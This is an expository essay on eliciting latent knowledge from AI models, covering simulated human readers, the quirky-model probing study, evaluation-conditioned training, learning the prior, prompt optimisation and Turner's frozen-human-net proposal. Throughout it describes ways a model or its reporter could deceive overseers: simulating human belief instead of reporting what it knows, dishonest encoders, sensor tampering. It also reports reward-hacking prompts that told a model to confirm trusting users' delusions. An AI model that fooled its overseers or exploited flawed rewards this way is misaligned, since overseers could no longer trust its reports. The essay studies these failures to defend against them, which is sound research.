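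A toy world from *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a forerunner of ARC's report, illustrates this. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step by fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many live cells there are in each large block. From these counts they infer whether the block is "still life", which never changes, or "soup", which keeps changing. The machine has the full grid. An adversary builds soup that regulates itself to keep its live-cell count constant. A machine that answers questions by converting its grid into counts, and then reasoning from the counts as people do, will call this soup still life. The post raises the concern that a model will easily learn to do this, since it takes very little beyond the model of the world and the grasp of human categories that the model needs anyway.

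Suppose we add a describer that prints the number of live cells in each block, and a person who reads its descriptions. The descriptions repeat what people could already see. The person says "still life", and so does a perfect copy of the person. A fluent paragraph could have the same defect. A describer trained to write accounts that people find convincing might describe what the footage suggests instead of what the network represents.

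Suppose instead that the describer prints how many cells in each block changed at the last step. The person needs only one simple rule, that any change means soup, to get the answer right, and so does a faithful copy of the person. They know no more about the world than the people who were fooled, but they have better evidence.

Even a good description doesn't help a person who cannot use it. If the describer spreads the same information over forty unfamiliar quantities, the person will probably rely on the cell counts instead, and a faithful copy of the person will do the same. Likewise, labellers who cannot understand a description of the coding model's state may judge the patch in front of them rather than guess at random as in the earlier example.

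The copy can also ignore the change figures even when the person reads them correctly. Suppose none of the labelled examples contains self-regulating soup. In every example the cell counts and the change figures lead to the same answer, so a model with access to both can match the person perfectly while using only the counts. This repeats the vault's problem at a later stage. A fidelity score on new examples of the same sort would not reveal it, because the counts and the change figures agree there too.

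Detecting the collapse requires pairs of cases that look the same from outside but have different correct answers, such as a block of true still life and a block of self-regulating soup with equal counts. Anything that relies only on observations must give both the same label. For the coding model, one could have it submit the same patch in two runs and, before one of them, show it a server log that implies the patch will fail in production. Overseers see the patch but not the log. If the simulated reader approves both submissions, overseers can give the descriptions of the model's state from the two runs to the person whom the reader simulates. If the person can tell them apart, the simulated reader is at fault; otherwise, either the descriptions lack the information or the person can't understand them.

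Withholding the patch from the simulated reader is an easier check to run, but a weaker one, because the description may contain enough information for the reader to reconstruct the patch.

People can build a matched pair only when they know the right answer, so matched pairs cover only cases that the vault's human operator could judge correctly. ARC's hard cases include tampering that people can't detect and that, as far as people can tell, has nothing in common with the tampering they can detect. A simulated reader might pass every matched pair that people can build and still miss this kind of tampering.

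### Alice, Bob and the labels a probe learns from

The theory leaves open which of two equally good reporters a network will learn in practice. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a small version of the problem to find out. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make mistakes that followed simple rules when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, and on questions about capitals he picks the most populous city in the region. They fine-tuned eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 quirky models.

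A probe served as the reporter. It was a simple linear classifier that took the activations of one layer and output a score for "true". The researchers trained the probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts the two differ, so the researchers could see which one it had learned. In the hardest test, which resembled the vault, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

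Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then computed how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53 on the hard questions, which is the floor, and a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also become harder.

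In the middle layers, probe outputs still mostly matched the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but in later layers they sometimes matched what the model was about to output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on the training distribution as it did at the best layer. An overseer could apply this rule because it needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

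They also built an alarm that learns the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers from Alice's easy questions, then flags cases that deviate from it. The alarm does not determine which answers are true. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. An overseer could use such an alarm to decide which of a simulated reader's labels to distrust.

These results are encouraging for cases where the labels are free of errors. They do not show that a reporter can overcome a labeller's mistakes, since every label from Alice was correct. In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's wrong answers did not switch to the model's correct output when they were applied to Alice's prompts, which suggests that they had learned Bob's mistakes. One method that looks for a consistent notion of truth without labels did not solve this problem either. It recovered 54%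 of the gap when its training data came from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it included all the data.

The quirky models are also an easy test in other ways. Fine-tuning taught them the correct answers directly, and Bob's mistakes follow a single rule per dataset, which is much simpler than a model of human belief. All the questions use human concepts such as sums, capitals and positive reviews, so there was no ontology mismatch. Even so, on one model, using many prompt templates instead of one lowered the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%, although the best method lost only 4 points.

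Later work with hidden information has a similar limitation. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. But the secret was an ordinary word that anyone would recognise. Mallen and colleagues had also planted the truth where a probe could find it, whereas a detector did little better than chance on the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained for approval.

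### Telling a model who is judging it

If the labels do contain mistakes, one could tell the model about them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds to each training example a short description of the evaluator whose feedback the model receives. After training, the model is given a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. Ordinary training rewards the model for satisfying a flawed evaluator. With the descriptions, the model can learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and perhaps extend that pattern to an ideal evaluator.

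They tried this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on political texts written from four slanted points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, then asked it for answers under the label "unbiased", which was not used in training. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right, and training partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. The description of the evaluator was a "suggestibility level", which was between 33% and 100% in training and 0% in the test. Both experiments included a control that shuffled the descriptions so they no longer matched the feedback.

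| Measure | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrong sums approved, as a share of all problems | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the users' sums were wrong, so a model trained without descriptions approved nearly all the wrong ones. Correct descriptions more than halved that number on average, but the model learned to respond to them in only six of the nine training runs.

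The political result is harder to interpret. Biased training data made the model much less even-handed, and the descriptions recovered slightly less than half of the loss. A model not trained on the biased data did better still, but it also refused to answer more often. A Claude model graded the answers and a related Claude model had written the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence only of the effect's direction.

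In the arithmetic experiment, correcting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. Honesty therefore earned more reward than flattery when suggestibility was below 67%, as it was in about half of the training. Without the descriptions, the two rewards averaged out to the same amount, which probably explains why the control models hardly changed. A model with correct descriptions had already seen honesty rewarded more at low suggestibility, so it only had to continue that pattern rather than work out what a good evaluator wants from bad evaluators alone.

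The paper also discusses the worry that a model may treat the description of an evaluator as a clue to how its developers really evaluate it, and so ignore the description when the evaluator plainly does not exist. Harris and colleagues think the model will take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but they are unsure.

The same technique could help train a simulated reader. Developers could record with each label how much training the labeller had and how long they spent on the description, then ask the model for the labels that someone with a year's study would give. The arithmetic experiment suggests this might work if better-trained labellers are already right about some descriptions that the others get wrong, because the data then contain a trend to extend. For descriptions that every labeller gets wrong, the data contain no such trend, and the model could answer with whatever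 people imagine an expert would say.

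## Learning the prior: imitating a person who has been given the machine's notes

Giving an ordinary person the right notes is one way to get an expert's answers without imagining the expert. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed that a machine search for notes that summarise more data than anyone could read. A person would answer questions using the notes, and a model would learn to imitate that person. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gave a simpler account of the scheme, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. ARC later objected that the notes that predict best might have no term for a human concept such as a diamond. Where human terms are enough, the scheme still provides the fullest argument for a specialised simulated reader.

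A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Neural networks have something similar, because many functions fit the same training examples and training settles on one for reasons such as how easily gradient descent finds it. Christiano objects that these tendencies determine how the network answers questions unlike those it trained on, even though they look nothing like the beliefs of a sensible person who has studied the examples. He wants human beliefs to determine those answers instead.

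### From reading everything to reading notes

Let D be a set of questions x with known answers y, and D* a set of questions whose answers nobody knows. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* questions about the years to come. Christiano builds up the scheme from easy cases.

If both sets are small, no machine learning is necessary, because a person can read all of D, learn from it and answer every question in D*.

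If D* is large but D is still small, the same person answers a random sample of D*, and a model learns to predict those answers and handles the rest. The model is already a simulated reader. Because the person has already generalized from the old questions to the new ones, the model only has to generalize from the sampled questions to others in D*, which neural networks do fairly well.

A commenter on the post pointed out that a model could still fail on purpose at a very low rate. Suppose it gives a catastrophic answer once in 100,000 questions on average. If it trains on 10,000 human answers and then answers 100,000 questions, it has a 90% chance of giving no such answer during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He defended the scheme by arguing that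 without human answers to D*, nobody could tell whether the model behaved well even on average.

The interesting case is the one where D holds billions of examples and the person has time for a few pages. Those pages are the notes, z. They might contain a few forecasting models, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The machine looks for the z that maximises

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

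where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in D. P_H(z) is the probability that the person gives to the notes being true, before seeing D. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that the person gives to the answer y when shown the question x and told to take the notes as true.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the examples are independent given the notes, a person who could read all of D would give z the probability

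P_H(z | D) = P_H(z) × Π P_H(y | x, z) / P_H(D)

and since P_H(D) is the same for every z, the notes that maximise the objective are the ones this person would find most probable. Nobody has to read D. The person judges one set of notes, or one example, at a time.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) remarks that the formula picks out a single best hypothesis, although Christiano says he wants z to express a range of beliefs. He would let the notes include statements of uncertainty, for example that an infection rate is between 2 and 3.

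A search might try millions of versions of z, far too many for a person to judge. Barnes therefore has models stand in for the person throughout:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are, and how plausible various answers are if the notes are true. Since few people can put a number on either, they compare pairs. One model learns to imitate the first kind of judgment and another the second.
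2. The machine searches for the z that scores best according to the two models.
3. As z changes, people judge the new versions and the models train again, so that they never have to score notes very unlike those they learned from.
4. People receive the final z and use it to answer a random sample of D*. A last model learns to imitate these answers and deals with the rest of D*.

### Huskies on snow

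Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed. All the huskies in D happen to stand on snow, but in D* some stand on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, and then fail to recognise huskies on grass. The people who will use the notes know what dogs are but cannot name the breeds.

The following numbers are invented. D has 100 photographs, and the search is down to two candidate notes. Logarithms are natural.

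| | Note A: huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like | Note B: huskies stand on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior | −10 | −15 |
| Probability given to each correct label | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Log probability of all 100 labels | −10.5 | −8.3 |
| Total | −20.5 | −23.3 |

Note B fits the photographs better, but people know that a dog's breed has to do with how it looks, not where it stands, so they give note B a much lower prior. Overall, note A scores 2.8 higher, which is odds of about 16 to 1 in its favor. People given note A will label a husky on grass correctly, and so will a model that imitates them.

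But note B gains about 0.022 with each further photograph, so it overtakes note A at 228 photographs. In Barnes's version, both notes fit equally well and the prior only has to break the tie, and a prior can do little more than that with billions of examples. The best hope is a third note saying that huskies are wolf-like and that most of these pictures happen to show snow. It could fit as well as note B without being absurd, and people would know how to apply it to a husky on grass.

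The same scheme could produce a guide to descriptions of an internal state. Suppose the coding model's operators have collected 50,000 lists of its active concepts, each from a run in which they first showed it a server log that settles whether its patch works. Then x is a list, y is what the log implied about the patch, and z is a guide to reading lists. The guide might include the rule that concepts 14, 88 and 131 usually appear together when the model predicts a failure. A person could use the guide to label lists from ordinary runs, and a simulated reader could imitate that person. In the chess study, Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it helped a student network choose AlphaZero's moves. Learning the prior would replace that student network with a model of the human pupil.

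### Notes too long to read

A large network learns more than a few pages can hold. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to explain how to find an edge by comparing pixels before describing ears and tails, and would be enormously long. Protein folding would be even harder to explain, since people have no intuition for it to build on.

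Christiano's answer is amplification, which splits a question until each part needs only a small piece of z. For example, the notes might run to a million pages, and the question might be about a photograph of a thick-coated dog. The person asks one copy of a model which chapters deal with thick coats, another what is written about ears in one of those chapters, and a third whether the ears in the photograph match. The smallest jobs require reading a page or less, so people can do them and supply the training labels. A person helped by copies that have learned the small jobs can then answer somewhat larger questions. The model learns to give those answers directly, its copies help with still larger questions, and so on. Eventually the model imitates someone who has in effect consulted all million pages, though nobody has read more than a few of them.

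The alternative is a debate in which both sides take everything in z as true and quote the passages that support their predictions for x. Barnes explained what z adds to a debate in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a physics problem is better solved through energy or through forces. Without z, each can only appeal to long experience with similar problems, and a judge would have to go back through the training data to check each such claim. The search for z goes through the data once, and later debates can quote the result.

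This partly relieves the shortage of labels described at the start. The answers in D come from records, so no reader needs to have understood the examples beforehand. People judge notes and short passages, which ordinary labellers may be able to do, and computation combines their judgments into answers that no labeller could have given alone.

The scheme depends on the task splitting cleanly into smaller judgments. If an answer rests on 50 judgments, each right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils it, the answer is right only about 60% of the time. The helpers can also bring back the problem the scheme was meant to avoid. A reader of Christiano's post objected that the helpers are neural networks, so if they learn to use the notes on D and then help with D*, they generalize from D to D*, which was supposed to be left to people. Christiano replied that one should train the helpers on both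 sets, or train separate helpers for each, and never use helpers trained on only one set for the other.

A harder problem is that people sometimes have no useful prior. They preferred note A because they know about dogs, but they know nothing about concepts 14, 88 and 131. They will therefore find a guide that links these concepts to an expected failure just as plausible as one that links them to the operators' habit of showing a log, even if only the first would hold in ordinary runs. With a flat prior, the choice between guides depends only on the data, as in ordinary machine learning. This is ontology mismatch again. Amplification can divide up a long guide, but it doesn't help people judge which unfamiliar rules are likely.

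### How plausible is a whole library?

It is unclear how anyone could judge how probable a million pages of notes are, even if they were written in familiar terms. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, 2022), which also records discussion with Rohin Shah and remarks by Evan Hubinger, illustrates the difficulty with five statements. Four describe a husky, in slightly different words, as a big fluffy dog much like a wolf, and the fifth is that tomatoes are usually red. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four husky statements are true is still about 0.9, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities as if the statements were independent would give 0.59.

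Statements are hard to sort into independent groups. A language model can produce a chain of sentences that leads by tiny steps from huskies to tomatoes, in which neighbouring sentences are almost equivalent, the two ends are unrelated, and there is no natural place to divide them. Grouping errors matter a great deal over a whole library, since a thousand independent statements, each 99% certain, have only about a 0.004% chance of all being true.

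Shah thought that ordinary debate could handle this. Suppose one debater claims that z has probability 10⁻³⁰, which is 10⁻¹³ for the first half times 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other claims 10⁻²⁴, because they put the second half at 10⁻¹¹. They then split the half they disagree about, and repeat this until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person can judge.

But the probability of that sentence depends on everything else in z, and the person can take in only a few other sentences. Irving replied that the protocol seems to assume that one can work out the probability of the whole from the probabilities of small groups. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die that this is not strictly true. One version of the example uses these two sets of statements about a roll:

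- "It is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3", "it is 1 or 4".
- "It is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3", "it is 2 or 3".

In both sets, each statement is true with probability 1/2, and each pair is true together with probability 1/4. But all three statements are true together with probability 1/4 in the first set and never in the second. A dishonest debater could accurately quote the pair probabilities as evidence that all three statements in the second set might well be true.

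Irving thinks an approximate version of the assumption might be enough with a safety margin, much as engineers rely on computer arithmetic that is slightly inexact but has known error limits. Nobody has worked out how large the margin would have to be, and Irving said he was not sure the scheme works.

Barnes suggested making part of the problem easier by asking people whether a particular change makes the notes better or worse, since the search only requires judging whether one version of z is more plausible than another. If the change is to a sentence about huskies, they can ignore most of the million pages. This fails for a sentence that many of the other pages depend on, and those are probably the sentences that matter most.

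Judging the notes as a whole can also expose contradictions between answers given in separate conversations, which justifies some of this trouble. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to prices, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it does not. A model asked about the two policies in separate conversations could recommend both without contradicting itself in either. If both recommendations have to rest on one z, the contradiction lowers the probability of the notes, which pushes the search towards removing it.

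One reader of Barnes's post objected that people are bad at judging even simple statements in advance, which is why they need science. Barnes answered that the considered judgment of an amplified human is the best prior available, and that the human could always defer to a neural network's prior if it seemed better. That is true, but deferring would defeat the purpose. In the AXRP interview, Barnes described notes that just tell the reader to copy the output of a big neural network. Such notes fit D perfectly, but everyone is left trusting the same black box as before. The human prior must penalize them enough that notes explaining some of what the network has learned can score higher.

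### Notes about the machine, or notes instead of it

Another worry is that a machine could give a pleasing explanation while working out its answer in some other way. A reader asked Barnes how the scheme differs from training a model to predict and explain, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing forces such a model's explanation to match its reasoning. In imitative generalisation, the notes are scored by how well people predict with them, and notes that leave out what matters lead to bad predictions.

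This is a good reply for a system that consists only of the notes and imitated people, but it is less helpful for supervising an existing model. Someone with perfect notes on dogs still couldn't tell from them whether a classifier already in use relies on snow. The scheme would replace that classifier with something more trustworthy, and developers will accept the replacement only if it performs about as well.

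Christiano came to think that this demand for performance shapes the notes, z. In 2020 he imagined z as a text far larger than the network, perhaps trillions of words, which another model would break down on request into simpler and simpler pieces. About a year later he wrote that he had largely given up this idea and expected z to reflect the structure of the ordinary, untrusted network. Irving also thinks z will probably end up being the weights of a network.

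Barnes had already sketched such a version, in which z is a neural network with written annotations, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. The search adjusts the weights and annotations together, so that people find the combination plausible and label photographs well when they believe the annotations. In this version the notes do describe a machine's internal state, and models of human readers score the description.

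If detectors of boats and aeroplanes are falsely annotated as detectors of ear shapes, people who rely on the annotations will mislabel dogs. If the snow detector is annotated as a husky detector, people will still do perfectly well on D, because every husky there stands on snow. Only the prior can help in that case, since people might notice that the supposed husky detector takes no input from the detectors for ears, tail or coat. Neither term of the objective penalises a false annotation that looks reasonable and changes no answer in D.

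Barnes compares this to Microscope AI, Chris Olah's proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and let people use that knowledge without ever running the network. Both need a way to present everything a network has learned in a form people can understand. Irving doubts this can be done without simplification. In a comment under *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he argues that if some of a model's reasoning is statistical, interpretability tools will have to simplify it to make it intelligible. The model would then be safe only if the part left out were too small to matter, or if the model acted only on the part people can read.

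### Whether the notes stay readable

Optimising notes for a high score may produce text that raises the score but that no person could understand. One commenter on Christiano's post expected a large z to contain such passages, including patterns that happen to steer the model that reads them. The commenter also worried that this model might itself store facts about the world, so that z would contribute little.

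Christiano replied that neither would help. The model that reads z is trained only to predict what a person would say, not the data, so storing extra facts does not help it. He said z will remain readable because "it has no purpose other than to help a human make predictions", and a passage people can't understand cannot improve their answers.

The argument is sound if people, or perfect copies of them, score the notes. In practice an imperfect copy scores them, and nonsense that raises the score counts as an improvement. Similarly, when Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summariser too hard, it produced texts that its reward model scored highly but people did not like. Barnes's third step, in which people keep judging the current notes, is meant to prevent this, and it should catch nonsense if they look often enough. Once the notes need amplification, though, "readable" means readable by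 a person helped by many model copies, and that person may not notice that a copy is responding to something other than the meaning of a passage.

### Strategies written down as prompts

No one seems to have implemented the full scheme. Barnes described it as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and told AXRP that no version yet looked workable. The nearest experiment is in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026). A commenter on that work noted that it resembled imitative generalisation, and knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation itself.

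Biddulph and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's learned strategies could be stored in plain English instead of in its weights. They used an existing method, GEPA, in which one language model, the executor, attempts many tasks under written instructions. Another, the optimiser, sees the attempts with their rewards and proposes better instructions. GEPA repeats this cycle and keeps the instructions that score best. The instructions serve as z, and the executor serves as the reader.

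They applied it to three tasks whose rewards had deliberate flaws:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint towards a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint.
- Conversations with users who held false or speculative ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and correcting sceptical ones.
- Word chains in which the model also had to criticise its own work. Honest criticism could cost it reward, because the model that graded the chain read it.

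A significant majority of the instructions that led the executor to exploit a flaw frequently described the exploit openly. The exploit appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models that the researchers trained on the same tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the conversation task, one set of instructions told the executor to look through its memories of the user for signs of "blind trust" and to confirm the suspicions of anyone who showed such signs.

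A language model then deleted the objectionable instructions. The flawed reward generally fell, exploitation became rarer, and performance rose on the measure the researchers cared about. The deletion works like a crude prior applied after the search, whereas Barnes would have people's judgment guide the search from the start.

On two of the three tasks, no readable instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which is the performance gap Christiano feared. Showing the optimiser examples of a trained model's behaviour narrowed the gap. This variant comes closer to describing an existing machine, because the instructions capture some of what the trained model learned, but whatever they miss remains in its weights.

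Some of the results bear directly on Christiano's exchange with the commenter. In an early version of the word-chain task, the executor already tended to skip the criticism, so the instructions didn't need to tell it to. A simulated reader that starts as a general language model could likewise have habits that the notes don't describe.

The instructions never became gibberish, probably because a language model wrote them. Methods that choose text by gradient descent can produce strings that look random and still control a model. But the instructions' effects were not always clear from their plain English. Biddulph and colleagues report that the deletions sometimes left harmless-looking remnants. One told the executor that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it more often copy answers from a fake script in the question. Another recommended words such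 as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the executor tended to endorse users' delusions with pseudoscience. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws the general distinction between a readable text and the behaviour it induces.

Biddulph and colleagues expect that a careful person could spot such remnants, which seems reasonable for one short prompt per training run but not for a million pages of notes. The executor was also an ordinary language model that had not been trained to imitate people using the notes. A person told to use the word "Quantum" would be very unlikely to conclude that someone's bathroom tiles are tracking that person, but a simulated reader built from a language model might respond to the word as the executor did. One could test this by giving people and the simulated reader the same notes, with and without the suspicious sentence, and checking whether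 their answers change in the same way.

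## Thinking through a frozen human model: making the machine explain itself in order to predict

Learning the prior would replace an opaque machine with notes and people who use them. Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* (2022) keeps the machine but runs part of its computation through a simulated human. Turner hoped the simulated human would be most useful when given an honest account of the situation, so that training the machine to predict well would also train it to produce honest accounts.

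The SmartVault setting comes from Christiano and colleagues, as does the goal of building a reporter that translates what the predictor represents instead of working out what a person would believe.

### The hand-off

Turner adds four components to the vault's predictor:

- The encoder turns the predictor's internal state into settings for the human net.
- The human net is a copy of the labeller's Bayes net, together with the labeller's way of reasoning with it. Turner assumes that the copy is perfect.
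- The decoder carries the human net's conclusions back into the predictor's state.
- The reporter reads the answers to questions off the human net.

The encoder is thus a describer and the human net a simulated reader. But the encoder sets the net's nodes directly instead of writing something for the reader to assess, so the simulated labeller starts out believing, say, that a robber is in the vault.

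Let n be the number of steps for which the whole system can think, and p the share of them that it spends in the human net. One prediction then goes as follows:

1. The predictor receives the first part of the video and the planned actions, and thinks for n(1 − p)/2 steps.
2. The encoder translates its state into the human net, which runs for pn steps.
3. The decoder passes the result back. The predictor thinks for the remaining n(1 − p)/2 steps and predicts the rest of the video.
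4. The encoder translates the predictor's final state into the human net, and the reporter answers the question.

With n = 300 and p = 1/3, the predictor runs for 100 steps, then the human net runs for 100, then the predictor runs for another 100. The predictor keeps its own state while the human net runs, so it can use the net as an extra resource, and information can also bypass the net.

Each training example consists of a video, a sequence of actions, a question and the labeller's answer. Turner describes the loss in words; as a formula it is

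L = L_video + λ · L_answer

where L_video measures errors in the predicted footage, L_answer measures errors in the answers, and λ sets how much the answers count. Training adjusts the predictor, encoder, decoder and reporter together to reduce L. It never changes the human net, which would otherwise be free to drift away from human reasoning.

### Why an honest encoding should pay

A human simulator already gets every training answer right, so the pressure for honesty has to come from L_video. Suppose that one step of human reasoning about an honestly described vault helps the prediction as much as 0.4 steps of the predictor's own thinking. The honest system then has the equivalent of 240 steps. A system that sends the human net something useless has only the predictor's 200, and should predict less well. (These figures are made up, and Turner gives none.)

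Turner also expected the reporter to become easier to train. People understand every situation in the training set, so with an honest encoder the simulated labeller reaches nearly the same state of mind as the real one. If the video shows a robber falling through a trapdoor, the human net already contains that belief, and the reporter only has to learn which nodes answer which question. Penalties on complexity failed in the original vault example because the translation from machine terms to human terms grows with the predictor. Here the encoder does the translation, and the reporter only has to read a human net of fixed size.

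This moves the difficulty to the encoder. One commenter asked why the encoder wouldn't fail in all the ways a reporter can. Turner had written in the post that learning the honest encoder was the remaining problem, and that solving it would be a big deal.

The design should reduce performance only slightly. At worst, the predictor ignores the decoder during training and works with 1 − p of its thinking time. After training, developers can set p to zero, let the predictor use all 300 steps itself and run the human net only for the report. The predictor might still perform worse, because it could have learned to think in ways that are easy to translate but less powerful. Turner was not sure how much this would matter.

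### Encoders that cheat

The simplest dishonest encoder takes the footage and actions from the predictor, works out what the labeller would conclude, and sets the human net to believe that conclusion. This gives perfect answers in training. But because the encoder has already done the labeller's reasoning, the human net adds nothing useful, and the system gets only 200 steps' worth of thinking instead of 240.

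This rebuttal holds only if the predictions can still improve. If the predictor gets every pixel right without help, honesty can't improve its predictions. To address this, Turner suggests setting p close to 1 in some training runs, so that the predictions have to depend mostly on the human net.

The predictor might instead erase everything except its finished prediction at the last moment, leaving the encoder with only the footage. Turner replies that a predictor that thinks until the end will predict slightly better. That is true, but the advantage may be only one step in 300, which is a weak incentive.

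A more careful encoder could cheat only when reporting. It would translate honestly halfway through, because the human net's help improves the prediction, then simulate the labeller at the end, when only the answer counts. Turner therefore draws both p and the time of the hand-off at random, including cases where p is exactly 0 or 1. The encoder should then be unable to distinguish translating for thinking from translating for reporting.

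A commenter worried that the predictor might change too, reasoning in human terms until the hand-off and in its own terms afterwards. The encoder would then be useless by the time of the report. The commenter suggested switching back and forth a random number of times, and Turner answered that his random schedule was a similar change. Repeated switching looks safer to me, because with only one hand-off, the decoder's work leaves traces in the predictor's state, and an encoder that detects them can infer that the next translation is for the reporter.

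Even with random timing, the encoder could give the human net beliefs that decay. The net would give the right answer if the reporter read it immediately, but if it kept running, it would drift into a state that helps the predictor and has nothing to do with the vault. Turner proposes letting the human net run for a while before the reporter reads it during training, so that its answers have to stay right after further thought. He thinks this would probably also exclude fragile beliefs that make no sense to the simulated labeller on reflection.

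A reader known as janus suggested another cheat, an encoder that translates honestly only when a person could understand the situation. It does as well in training as an honest encoder, because people understand every training example. Turner finds it implausible that a network would learn such a check, but allows that the encoder might count as a counterexample under ARC's strict rules.

The encoder may behave this way even without an explicit check. Turner also raises the possibility that the predictor passes on only the aspects of a situation that people can understand, because the human net is good at thinking about those. In the frozen-camera example, the guard's net can reason about where a thief is walking but has no node for the voltage on a wire. Training for better predictions would do little to make the encoder work out what the voltage means for the diamond and put that into human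 terms. The simulated guard would then assume that the camera works, as a real guard normally would.

### Cameras that do not exist

Evan Hubinger found the counterexample that Turner accepts. The encoder computes what extra cameras around the vault would show if someone had installed them, and feeds these imaginary videos, undoctored, to the human net. In training, the videos give the simulated labeller an accurate picture of what the predictor represents. The human net's thinking should therefore help about as much as it would with an honest translation, and the answers are also right, so the loss does not favour the honest encoder.

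In some situations outside training, the imaginary cameras would also show a false picture. The predictor then represents the diamond as gone, but every feed shows it on its pedestal, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a related plan to show people predicted readings from hypothetical sensors, and explains how even a camera that doesn't exist could be fooled. The vault's AI might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. If the extra camera had been there, the AI would have found it too, so the correct prediction of what it would have shown may be a tampered picture. In a more extreme case, tiny machines take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies that look the same from outside, and no possible sensor would reveal the change. If someone broke an egg to test them, the machines could imitate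 the sound of the shell and make a yolk in time.

Hubinger's encoder conveys nothing false, but it takes a representation of where the diamond is and turns it back into the kind of evidence people already misread.

### The human net as spare computing power

A commenter on Turner's post asked why training would keep the imaginary cameras showing the vault at all. The encoder could show the human net several clips and let it pick the most realistic, without passing on anything about the diamond. Worse, gradient descent might use the net as a "reservoir", a fixed computation that one trained component stimulates and another reads, regardless of what the activity would mean to a person. Turner replied that he thought this would happen with the current architecture. He had argued that the honest arrangement would solve the problem, but had not claimed that it was the only arrangement with the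 lowest loss.

ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes one way this could work. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The encoder makes the simulated labeller believe that a computer in the corner of the room is running that calculation and that its output will decide what happens next. The labeller then has to work through the calculation to make its prediction. If 100 human steps now replace 90 predictor steps, the system has the equivalent of 290 predictor steps, compared with the honest system's 240. But the human net's beliefs have almost no connection with the vault.

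The reporter still has to give right answers in training. Leo Gao, who commented on the proposal, pointed out how it might do so and help the decoder predict without translating honestly. The encoder simulates the labeller, puts the right answers into the nodes that the questions depend on, and uses the rest of the human net to store its own work for the decoder. Honest translation, unlike simulation, probably gets harder as the predictor grows, so training could come to favour cheating as machines become more capable, which is when overseers most need the translation.

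Even an encoder that uses the human net as a reasoner might do better by giving it false information. If the simulated labeller has a consistent bias, the decoder can correct for it afterwards, so the encoder can still give a true account. But if the labeller's reasoning has other flaws, a distorted account might lead to more useful conclusions than a true one. Developers could replace the labeller's reasoning with perfect inference, but this would make the method harder to transfer to real people, whose thinking may not fit a neat Bayes net.

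A dishonest encoder and a dishonest reporter might also keep each other dishonest. If the encoder is dishonest, an honest reporter gets some questions wrong, and training may push it towards simulating the labeller. Once the reporter does that, training no longer pushes the encoder to improve. Turner leaves open whether training would end up in this state.

He also asks whether the scheme would fail with a simulated person of low intelligence. He would count that as a bad sign, since the method seems unlikely to become reliable suddenly somewhere between a dull person and a clever one. The example of the computer in the corner suggests that intelligence is the wrong thing to vary, because a cleverer human net might give more honest help but would also be a better computer.

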